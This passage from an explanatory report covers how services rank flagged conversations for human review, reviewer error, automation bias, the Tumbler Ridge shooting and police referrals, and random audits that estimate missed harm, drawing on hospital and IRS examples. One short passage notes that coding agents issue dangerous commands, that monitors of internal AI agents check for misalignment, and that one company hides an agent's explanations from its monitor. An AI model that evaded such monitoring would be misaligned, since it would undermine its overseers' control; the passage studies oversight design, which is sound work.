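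Lee and colleagues recommend choosing between classifiers by simulating the review queue and comparing the harm their delays cause, because two equally accurate classifiers can perform very differently there. Confusing an urgent class with a trivial one can be disastrous, far worse than confusing two classes that reviewers treat almost identically.

The harm rate can also change while a case waits. In the example from Gocmen and colleagues, reviewers do best to leave a new video for one period to see whether it spreads. Their method produces this order by setting a value on reviewers' time, equal to the harm a review could prevent on the next-best case. In this example, that is the 10 units of harm a text post does over its lifetime. A case's priority is its harm in the current period plus its expected later harm, but later harm counts only up to that value.

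- A new text post has a priority of 2 + 8 = 10.
- A new video has a 50% chance of spreading and doing 24 more units of harm, which count as 10, so its priority is 3 + 5 = 8.
- A video that has started to spread has a priority of 6 + 10 = 16.

Reviewers therefore take spreading videos first, then text posts, then new videos. In simulations, the method's advantage was smaller for online adverts than for ordinary posts. A version given each video's future views did much better than any method that could be used in practice. Platforms could therefore gain from predicting views better, although some uncertainty about future views is unavoidable.

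### What hospitals learned from reordering scans

Hospitals have tested reordering the review queue with real patients. Radiologists usually read non-emergency scans in order of arrival, and triage software moves scans with suspected urgent findings to the front. The US Food and Drug Administration created a device category for such software in 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's product for patients with suspected strokes.

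The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) states that a device in this category "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The device also must not mark where on the image the problem is. The FDA lists delays to other patients as a risk, and manufacturers must show that the software provides effective triage, for example by reducing the time before a specialist sees an urgent scan. In April 2026 the agency refused to exempt such products from premarket review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

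A queueing model by FDA researchers helps to predict where such software saves time. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, conclude that it helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. In their simplest version, one radiologist interrupts other work whenever the software flags a scan. Suppose each scan takes 10 minutes to read, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software flags 90% of them along with 10% of healthy patients. Average waits are then:

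| | Radiologist busy 90% of the time | Radiologist busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the software | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Flagged patients | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Unflagged patients | 109 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All patients with the disease | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |

The software shortens the average sick patient's wait by 77 minutes in the busy department and 8 minutes in the quiet one. The average wait across all patients stays the same, because reordering only moves the waiting from some patients to others. The software misses one sick patient in ten, and in the busy department those patients wait 19 minutes longer than they would without it.

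Hospital results fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review of the field, cites a hospital study in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites another study of brain bleeding, in emergency settings, in which the average time to a report fell only from 75 minutes to 69. Radiologists there were already reading the scans quickly, so the software had little waiting time to remove. Scans of cancer patients with unsuspected blood clots in their lungs otherwise waited for days, and their median wait fell to 91 minutes.

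However, a faster report may not lead to faster treatment. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Radiologists could see the software's findings every day, but on randomly chosen days the software also moved suspicious X-rays up the list. This reduced the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without reordering. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

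Even if the diagnosis had also come 13 hours earlier, a 46-day wait would have been only about 1% shorter. Most of the delay came after the report, while patients waited for scans and appointments. An earlier study by members of the same team changed those later steps too. Staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

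Reviewers' mistakes may also matter more than the order in which they read cases. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report was normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of the 53 cancers were probably hard to see, so better reading wouldn't have removed the whole difference.

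An AI company should measure the time from a harmful conversation to the action that stops further harm. If its enforcement team takes three days to close an account, reviewing the case two hours sooner achieves very little.

### Starvation and expiry

A strict ranking can leave some types of case without any reviews, which queueing theorists call starvation. In one simulation by Lykouris and Weng, text posts always formed the longest queue, so reviewers never saw a video, although 95% of the videos were harmful. Because the software had no reviewed videos to learn from, it left them all up. Lykouris and Weng solved this by adding a separate queue with room for one post of a type for which the software's predictions were still uncertain. Reviewers always took that post first.

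Services can also give each queue a share of reviewing time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, where A and C contained most of the valuable cases. With few reviewers, finishing A before starting B, and B before starting C, prevented more harm than sharing time among the groups, because reviewers spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, giving B 40% of the time and dividing the rest between A and C prevented more harm, because reviewers reached C sooner. The best shares depend on staffing, so a service should recalculate them when it hires.

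Another remedy is to raise a case's priority as it waits. Facebook tested a formula that added a bonus for waiting time to the probability that a case was serious enough to escalate. A larger bonus meant fewer missed deadlines but longer waits for the serious cases. This remedy works if reviewers have time for every case. In the invented service, where reviewers read one conversation in 1,000, a bonus that kept growing would eventually fill the list with old, mostly harmless conversations.

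It makes sense to separate cases that someone must answer, such as appeals, from those that reviewers will read only if they have time. The first group needs enough staff to read every case, and raising a case's priority as it waits helps to meet deadlines. Cases in the second group should expire when they are no longer worth reviewing.

The expiry date depends on how quickly a review loses its value. Suppose the harm that reviewers can still prevent halves every day. A day-old conversation then needs twice the chance of harm to be as worth reviewing as a new one, so it must score about 3.35 when the cut-off is 3.12. Reviewers have already read everything that scored that high, even during the surge, when they stopped at 3.31, so the service can clear the list every night and lose almost nothing. This also prevents the nine-day backlog.

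If the value of reviewing a case falls by only 10% a day, as it might when a review can lead to a ban for a repeat offender, old cases are sometimes worth keeping. After a day on which harmful and harmless traffic both doubled, the highest-scoring unread cases have nearly a 5% chance of being harmful, compared with 2.5% for the last new conversation that reviewers read on a normal day, so some of them are worth adding to the next day's list. If only harmless traffic doubled, even the highest-scoring unread cases have about a 2.2% chance, so none are worth keeping.

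The service should record an expired case as unreviewed. If it instead marks the case as closed with no violation, a monitor later trained on those records will learn to treat harmful conversations that nobody reviewed as harmless.

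## Reviewing a case and deciding what follows

The example of the invented service has so far assumed that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read, but real reviewers miss some. In a ranking design, their mistakes matter as much as the monitor's, because a person decides what happens to each case. If reviewers overlook 16% of the 91 harmful conversations on the daily list, they find 76, and recall falls from 45% to 38%. Cutting the audit budget almost in half would lower recall by about the same amount.

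### A review from start to finish

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, that may involve violence:

1. Software flags a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case or lowers its priority, decides that the user broke a rule, or escalates the case.
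4. Investigators assess the overall risk of escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

For serious violations, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists milder measures, such as warnings and partial restrictions. The choice depends partly on how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken rules before. Users can appeal.

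These outcomes differ greatly in what they cost a user who did nothing wrong:

| Outcome | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | None beyond the reading itself |
| Warn | Annoyance, and perhaps reluctance to ask similar questions |
| Ban | No access until an appeal succeeds |
| Escalate | More people read more of the user's conversations |
| Report to the police | A police visit or an arrest, which no appeal can undo |

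The earlier rule for blocking, p > C / (L + C), applies separately to each step a reviewer might take. C is the harm done by taking that step against a harmless user, and L is the harm the step would prevent. A 5% chance of harm may therefore justify a warning but not a ban.

Reviewers should therefore record what they think the user was doing separately from what they did about it. If managers later decide that a 5% chance of violence is enough for a police report, they can search the records for cases that meet the new standard, which they couldn't do if the records contained only "banned" or "dismissed".

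Software can take some of the milder steps without a reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account. Ending a single chat by mistake does little harm, because the user can start another.

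### Rare targets are easy to miss

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

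Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), and many realised that they had seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. But Wolfe and colleagues found the effect again in a series of experiments in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Their volunteers could still tell targets from other objects, but wanted more evidence before they answered "yes".

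The effect also occurs among experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Ranking reduces this problem because a larger share of the cases reviewers see are harmful. In the invented service, 0.02% of all conversations are harmful, compared with 9.1% of those on the list. That is close to the rate in the experiment where one image in ten contained a tool. The 16% miss rate from that experiment is only a rough guide, since reading a conversation differs from searching an image. Reviewers may do worse on types of harm that are rare within the list. For example, if they see fraud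 every hour and a planned attack once a month, they may mistake the plan for fiction.

In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers stay alert when targets became rare again. A service could start each shift with such a session. It could also plant known harmful cases in the queue, as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

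Replacing the last 50 cases on each day's list with planted ones would lose about one real find a day. After a week, the reviewers' answers on the 350 planted cases would be enough to estimate their miss rate to within about four percentage points. The planted cases have to look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise them instead of the harm.

Low prevalence may also help explain why Anthropic's paid testers refused so few of the coding agent's dangerous commands, since each session contained only one. Fatigue and low stakes could have had the same effect, so the study doesn't show how much low prevalence contributed.

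### Whether to show reviewers the score

A suspicion score is evidence, so ignoring it discards information. But a reviewer who trusts it too much only repeats the monitor's assessment, and the service pays for human review without getting an independent judgment.

The best-known field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Software uses county records to estimate the risk of serious trouble later, such as the child's removal from home, and gives screeners a score from 1 to 20. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline one.

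A software fault caused some screeners to see wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

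Radiologists in a later experiment did much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 of them assess 50 mammograms, with suggested assessments that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the images correctly, and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 46% and 20%.

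The two studies probably differ because the people in them had different information. The screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, and the fault hadn't affected either source. The radiologists had only the image that the supposed AI system had also assessed. The Allegheny result is also less certain, since the errors came from a fault and not from a randomised experiment. A reviewer who sees only the text that the monitor scored is more like the radiologists, which is another reason to show reviewers the account's history and the conversation around the flagged passage.

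Reviewers can wrongly dismiss a monitor's flags as well as defer to them too readily. In the English chest X-ray trial, radiologists reported dozens of cancer cases as normal although the software had flagged them.

A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the score, then decide whether to change it. The service can then count how often the score changed a decision and how often the change was right. Even with the score hidden, reviewers who know they are reading from the top of a ranked list can guess that it is high. In the invented service, 40 of the first 100 conversations are harmful, compared with only about three of the last 100. Shuffling the cases within small batches would hide most of this information while still putting the most urgent batches first.

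The monitor's opinion is harder to hide when an AI system has already investigated the case. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that monitor the company's internal AI agents before humans respond, starting with probes of the model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. A written investigation can influence a reviewer more than a number can, because it gives reasons. Anthropic hides a coding agent's explanations from the agent's monitor, and a service could similarly have reviewers read the original log before the investigator's conclusion.

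### When to ask for a second opinion

Second opinions take review time, so a service should seek them for cases where the first reviewer is most likely to be wrong or a mistake would have the worst consequences.

The score helps reviewers find harmful conversations they missed. Suppose again that reviewers overlook 16% of harmful conversations, regardless of where these rank on the list. Of the 100 highest-scoring conversations, reviewers dismiss about 66, and about six of those are harmful. Rereading one of the 66 therefore has about a 10% chance of finding a harmful conversation, compared with 2.5% for reading the last new conversation on the list. Fewer than 1% of the conversations dismissed from the other 900 are harmful, so reading new conversations is a better use of time than rereading those.

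The two options are about equally good near the 140th place. If reviewers reread the roughly 100 dismissed cases above that point and skipped the last 100 new ones, they would find about 80 harmful conversations a day instead of 76.

Second opinions also reduce wrongful bans. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless conversations to be harmful, and ban every user they judge harmful. They would ban nine harmless users a day along with 76 harmful ones. Requiring a second reviewer to agree would take about 85 more reviews a day and reduce wrongful bans to about one every 11 days, but 12 of the 76 harmful users would also escape a ban. A second review is worth requiring before a ban or a police report, but it makes little sense for a warning.

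These figures assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but someone who convincingly poses as a crime novelist can fool both. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's decision, and should have different expertise if the case is hard to understand.

A more general trigger is how severe the harm could be. OpenAI sends a case for in-depth investigation when there are signs of serious real-world harm, even if the first reviewer can't tell how likely the harm is.

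### When reviewers choose their own order

The calculations so far assume that people read cases in list order, but volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit often don't. They work from a queue of posts and comments that users have reported or software has held back. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports how 110 moderators, who look after more than 400 communities, said they use this queue.

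Of the 106 moderators who used the queue, 56 worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still active, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Other moderators started with users' reports, posts that software had held back, or comments, which are more likely to contain personal attacks. A few cleared the easy cases before the old or serious ones. One moderator advised newcomers to begin with users' reports but began with the held-back posts.

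Starting with the easy cases makes a reviewer look productive, but it would undermine a ranking by delaying the cases that most need a person. Some moderators also skipped difficult items, hoping a more experienced colleague would take them, and some left no note. In a ranked list with a cut-off, a skipped case near the top could expire without anyone noticing.

Reddit doesn't sort its queue by predicted harm, however, so these moderators weren't rejecting a good ranking. They were also unpaid volunteers reporting their own habits, and Bajpai and Chandrasekharan wanted to record the variety of practices, not measure how common each one is. Paid reviewers with a fixed procedure might follow the order more closely.

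Reviewing cases out of order can be useful. The moderator whose comparison gave the study its title treats reports like smoke alarms, because a cluster of them probably means a bigger fire. That moderator deals with the whole thread before returning to smaller problems. A monitor that scores each comment separately could miss such a cluster.

The study also suggests what a review tool needs:

- **Context.** Over 84% of moderators at least sometimes left the queue to check the surrounding discussion, the user's history or earlier decisions, even though newer versions of the queue show some of this.
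- **Colleagues.** While reviewing, 58% consulted other moderators and 38% didn't.
- **One reviewer per case.** About three quarters (74.5%) had found that another moderator was working on the same item. The site shows who else is active, but one moderator called these signs too subtle and unreliable to use.
- **Several actions per case.** Items disappear from the queue after the first action, which annoys moderators who want to delete a comment, lock the discussion and ban the user.

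An AI company can solve most of these problems by giving each case to one reviewer and keeping it open until that reviewer closes it. If a reviewer skips a case, which should be allowed, the tool should pass it to a colleague instead of returning it to the list. Reviewers also need a way to open related cases together when they notice a pattern.

### Tumbler Ridge

Even a good monitor and attentive reviewers may not prevent harm if the rule for escalating cases is wrong. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), OpenAI's software flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's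 leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the posts didn't meet its threshold for contacting police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

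About eight months before the attack, the monitor flagged the account that OpenAI banned, and the people who read its posts took them seriously. A better monitor, a larger audit budget or a different ranking of cases wouldn't have changed what happened next, because the decision depended on the rule for contacting the police, which required the danger to be imminent. Even a reviewer who knew that an attack was eight months away might have had to conclude that the danger wasn't imminent.

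Detection did fail later, when OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed a second ChatGPT account that the attacker used. OpenAI discovered the account after her name became public. A ban stops a user from getting further help through one account, but it also stops the company from seeing what that user does next. If a user seems dangerous enough to ban for planning violence, the service should at least put extra effort into recognising a new account.

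Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's changes in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, since a user might be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. The company also promised to improve its detection of returning users and to reassess its monitors' thresholds periodically.

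O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so they apparently weren't only a response to the attack. If the looser rule was already in force before 10 February, applying it to old cases might have led OpenAI to report the account in time. Whenever a service loosens its rule for escalating cases, it should recheck the cases it closed under the old rule, starting with those its reviewers disagreed about.

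Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserts that one phone call to the police could have done so (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so one more warning might have made no difference.

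A report to the police might also have mattered more because they knew about the guns. OpenAI's reviewers could see only what she had typed, but the police could have combined it with what they had seen at her home. This is a good argument for reporting at a lower probability of harm when the recipient can check information that the reviewer can't.

Outsiders can't judge how alarming the posts were. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

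After an attack, it is also easy to overlook the other users whose conversations looked similar. Suppose that one in 1,000 users who alarm reviewers this much would carry out an attack, and that a police visit would prevent half of those attacks. Preventing one attack would then take 2,000 reports, and 1,998 of them would concern people who would not have attacked anyone. The reports could still be worthwhile if they prevented eight deaths, depending on what the police do to the other 1,998 people. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

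### Two hundred police referrals

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. It didn't publish a figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria have changed the number of referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement also omitted which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many users or conversations they came from.

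Without these figures, 200 referrals could be too many or too few. Referring 200 of 20,000 escalated cases that investigators examined would suggest a strict rule, while referring 200 of 250 would suggest a loose one. A useful report would give the number of cases at each step, from flag to referral, and what the police found. It would also count attackers who had used ChatGPT but whom the company never reported, since data on successful referrals would leave them out. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but hasn't committed to including any of these figures.

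One of the two example cases OpenAI linked to shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be for the user. According to Rijo, a Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. These dates put his arrest around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter covered by OpenAI's count.

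His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a question about killing means something different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story. A service that reports a user should therefore send both sides of the conversation, and its reviewers should read both sides before it does.

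OpenAI reports suspected child abuse far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of different users may be lower because OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, according to its earlier report on child safety.

The rules also differ, because OpenAI reports abuse images and threats to children's safety whenever it identifies them, without having to predict an imminent attack. The center reviews the reports before passing them to the police. A similar organisation for threats of violence could let AI companies report less certain cases without sending the police to every reported user.

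### What human reading costs users and reviewers

The invented service's reviewers read 909 harmless conversations a day, or about 330,000 a year. Some of these conversations will be about an illness, a divorce or a crime against the user. If the service automatically blocked the same 1,000 conversations instead, those users would get no reply, but nobody would read what they wrote. Users notice a block and can complain about it, but they will usually never know that a stranger has read their conversation.

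OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and requires confidentiality. A service can also hide names and show reviewers the flagged passage first, letting them open the rest of the conversation only if they need it. They often will, judging by how many Reddit moderators look for context. Automatic blocking also requires some human reading, because someone has to handle appeals and check the monitor's mistakes, though users who appeal have at least asked for a person to look at their case.

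Reading harmful material can also injure reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A good ranking increases this exposure because it is meant to put the most harmful material in front of reviewers. Each of the invented service's 14 reviewers reads six or seven harmful conversations a day. If they read randomly chosen conversations instead, the whole team would see about one harmful conversation every five days.

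Automatic blocking can reduce this exposure if reviewers don't have to confirm the blocks. With a threshold of 4, reviewers would read about 61 harmful conversations a day instead of 91, but the service would wrongly block 32 users. The service can also limit how long people work on the most disturbing types of case, rotate them to other work and pay for counselling.

Managers should count the loss of privacy and the strain on the reviewer when they decide how many cases to review. In the earlier calculation, a review cost $2.50 in wages, and the last review each day was worthwhile if a harmful conversation caused a loss of more than about $330. If privacy loss and strain add another $1 per review, that threshold rises to about $470.

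## Sampling the cases the ranking leaves out

The invented service's reviewers find 91 harmful conversations a day, but they cannot know that another 109 scored too low to reach them. Because of selective labels, they can calculate precision from their own results but not recall, which also depends on the harmful conversations they never saw.

### How a blind spot survives

Suppose 50 more harmful conversations a day start to appear, all romance scams in a language the monitor handles poorly. It scores them like harmless conversations, with an average of 0, so reviewers see one about every 22 days. Recall falls from 45% to 36%, but the number of harmful conversations found each day, the precision and the cut-off barely change.

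Retraining the monitor on the reviewers' decisions doesn't help. A year of reviews covers 365,000 conversations, of which about 17 are romance scams in this language, so the new monitor learns almost nothing about them.

Lykouris and Weng explain why a bonus for uncertain cases, like the one in Meta's ranker, solves only part of this problem. The bonus reflects what a review might achieve for that post, but not how the reviewer's answer could help classify later posts of the same type. They also object to setting aside a fixed group of staff to label posts, because such a group can't adjust to busy and quiet periods. Their own solution, the one-place queue described earlier, sends reviewers the posts whose labels would most improve the software. But it doesn't choose each post with a known probability, so only a random audit can show how much harm the service still misses.

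### How little a simple random audit finds

The simplest audit draws 100 of the 999,000 unreviewed conversations each day. About one in 9,200 of them is harmful, so reviewers will find one roughly every 92 days. After a month, they will have read 3,000 conversations and most likely found no harmful ones.

A month in which all 3,000 sampled conversations are harmless is weak evidence that the service misses few harmful ones. If a share q of the unreviewed conversations is harmful, the chance that 3,000 draws are all harmless is (1 − q)^3,000, which falls to 5% when q is 0.1%. The service can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmful conversations a day. If it were missing 1,000 a day, its recall would be 8%.

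Reviewers find many more harmful conversations if they draw from the band of scores just below the cut-off. The last column shows how long they would take, on average, to find one if all 100 daily draws came from that band.

| Score | Unreviewed conversations per day | Harmful ones among them | Days per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.12 | 21,900 | 77 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 135,900 | 27 | 50 |
| Below 1 | 841,200 | 5 | about 1,850 |

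If all the draws come from the top band, reviewers find about 11 harmful conversations in 30 days, enough to see what kinds of harm the monitor underrates and to give it some new training examples. If these reviews replace the last 100 places on the main list, reviewers lose about three of the 91 harmful conversations they now find there each day. If the service pays for the reviews separately at $2.50 each, they cost $250 a day. The calculations below assume separate payment, so the list still ends at 3.12.

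But almost 98% of the romance scams score below 2, a range this audit never samples. Some of the draws have to come from the lower bands, even though reviewers will hardly ever find anything there.

### Weighting each find

Suppose the service draws 60 conversations a day from the top band, 30 from the middle one and 10 from the lowest. A conversation's chance of selection is then one in 365 in the top band, one in 4,530 in the middle and one in 84,100 in the lowest. To estimate the total missed harm, the service adds up the inverse of these chances over all its finds:

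estimated missed harm = Σ 1/π

where π is the probability with which the service drew each harmful conversation it found. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a harmful conversation with a one in 365 chance of selection counts as 365 if the service draws it and as 0 if it doesn't, which averages out at 1.

In a typical year, reviewers would find 77 harmful conversations in the top band, two in the middle and none in the lowest. The estimate is (77 × 365 + 2 × 4,530) / 365, or about 102 missed conversations a day, compared with a true number of 109. Reviewers also find 91 a day from the list, so the estimated recall is 47%, close to the true 45%. Of the harmful conversations missed, 29% scored 2 or below, but without the weights the service might conclude that hardly any did, because 77 of its 79 finds scored above 2.

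Sampling still reveals little about conversations with the lowest scores. A year's 3,650 draws from below 1 have a 98% chance of finding no harmful conversations, and that result would show only that the band probably contains fewer than 700 a day. If reviewers find even one, it adds 230 a day to the estimate. The service should therefore report the lowest band separately, with its upper limit, instead of combining it with the others in a single total. Lowering that limit to 50 a day would take about 50,000 draws with no harmful conversations, which is 50 days of work for the whole review team.

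The weights are correct only if the service records each probability when it makes the draw and reviewers read every case drawn. If reviewers skip long conversations, those conversations have an unknown chance of being counted. Reviewers also shouldn't know which cases come from the audit. The experiments with luggage images showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and harmful cases would be extremely rare in a separate pile of audit cases. Mixing the 100 audit cases into the main list avoids this, since about 8% of the combined list is harmful.

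Financial auditors use unequal chances for a different reason. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars from a company's accounts and check the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is then ten times as likely to be drawn as a $1,000 one, so auditors spend most of their time where an error would cost most. A service could sample by severity in the same way. For example, it could draw conversations about explosives with ten times the usual probability and give each problem it finds in them a tenth of the usual weight.

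### Random audits of tax returns

Through its National Research Program (NRP), the US IRS audits a random sample of tax returns, checking nearly every line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, and to train DIF, the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) reports that the IRS doesn't train the formula on the results of ordinary audits. Leaving them out avoids the problem of selective labels, because those returns were chosen for looking suspicious.

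A misuse monitor can't copy this because harmful conversations are too rare. The NRP used to examine about 15,000 returns a year, and the same number of random conversations from the invented service would contain only three harmful ones. Ignoring the non-random audits also wastes information, since Henderson and colleagues found that models did better when they learned from those too. A service should train on both random and non-random cases, giving each random case the weight from the previous calculation.

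Random audits are easy to cut when money is short. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the NRP sample at 45,000 returns for 2001, about 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Other things being equal, the drop from 14,200 to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error. Estimates for small groups are affected most. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but newer samples have included fewer than 500 a year. In Britain, TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* reports that about half of the official tax gap estimate for small businesses is based on random audits of 337 companies, too few to separate honest mistakes from evasion.

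The IRS now uses machine learning to draw its sample so that it can get more from fewer audits. It groups returns by how much they might reveal about types of error that NRP audits haven't found before or haven't found recently, then selects 1,500 at random from these groups. Every return has some chance of selection. The IRS then picks another 2,500 returns that are likely to produce a large tax change. An AI company could similarly draw more often from conversations unlike any its reviewers have recently read.

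The IRS selected 4,000 returns by each method for 2019, which was a good way to compare them, but it dropped the old method without waiting for the results. GAO later noted that the IRS wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, and that by May 2025 its work on a process for validating the new models was on hold.

A random audit also finds only what the examiner notices. The NRP audits for 2014 to 2016 pointed to $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported. The IRS raised this to $278 billion by comparing examiners who had audited similar items and estimating what the best of them would have found if they had done every audit. The adjustment can't include anything that all examiners miss. When specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at some of the same returns as the usual examiners, the two groups generally picked out different problems.

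The invented service couldn't compare its reviewers this way, because six or seven finds a month shared among 14 people are too few to show who is better. It could use the planted cases described earlier instead. If reviewers overlook 16% of those, the service should divide its estimate of missed harm by 0.84, which raises it from 102 conversations a day to 121.

Tax audits are also slow. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projected gap of $696 billion for 2022 is based on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the update due in autumn 2025 is late. In September 2026, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still listed 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of the total tax owed. An AI company can review a conversation within a day, so slow reviews don't justify relying on an old estimate of recall.

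### Audits that both find and measure

The IRS runs its random audits separately from the ones meant to bring in money. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They ran a simulation using the results of random audits from the IRS's National Research Program from 2006 to 2014. For each year, a program selected 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. It also had to estimate the average unreported tax for the whole pool.

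Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by the extra tax that a model predicts. It picks a group with a probability that rises with the group's predictions, then picks a return at random within that group. One setting controls how steeply the probability rises, and another sets a minimum probability for each group. Since every return has a known probability of being picked, the method can weight its results as in the example above.

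| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
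| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random returns only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adding some randomness reduced the extra tax only slightly. The confidence intervals overlap for every method except the purely random one, so the small losses in the table may be due to chance.

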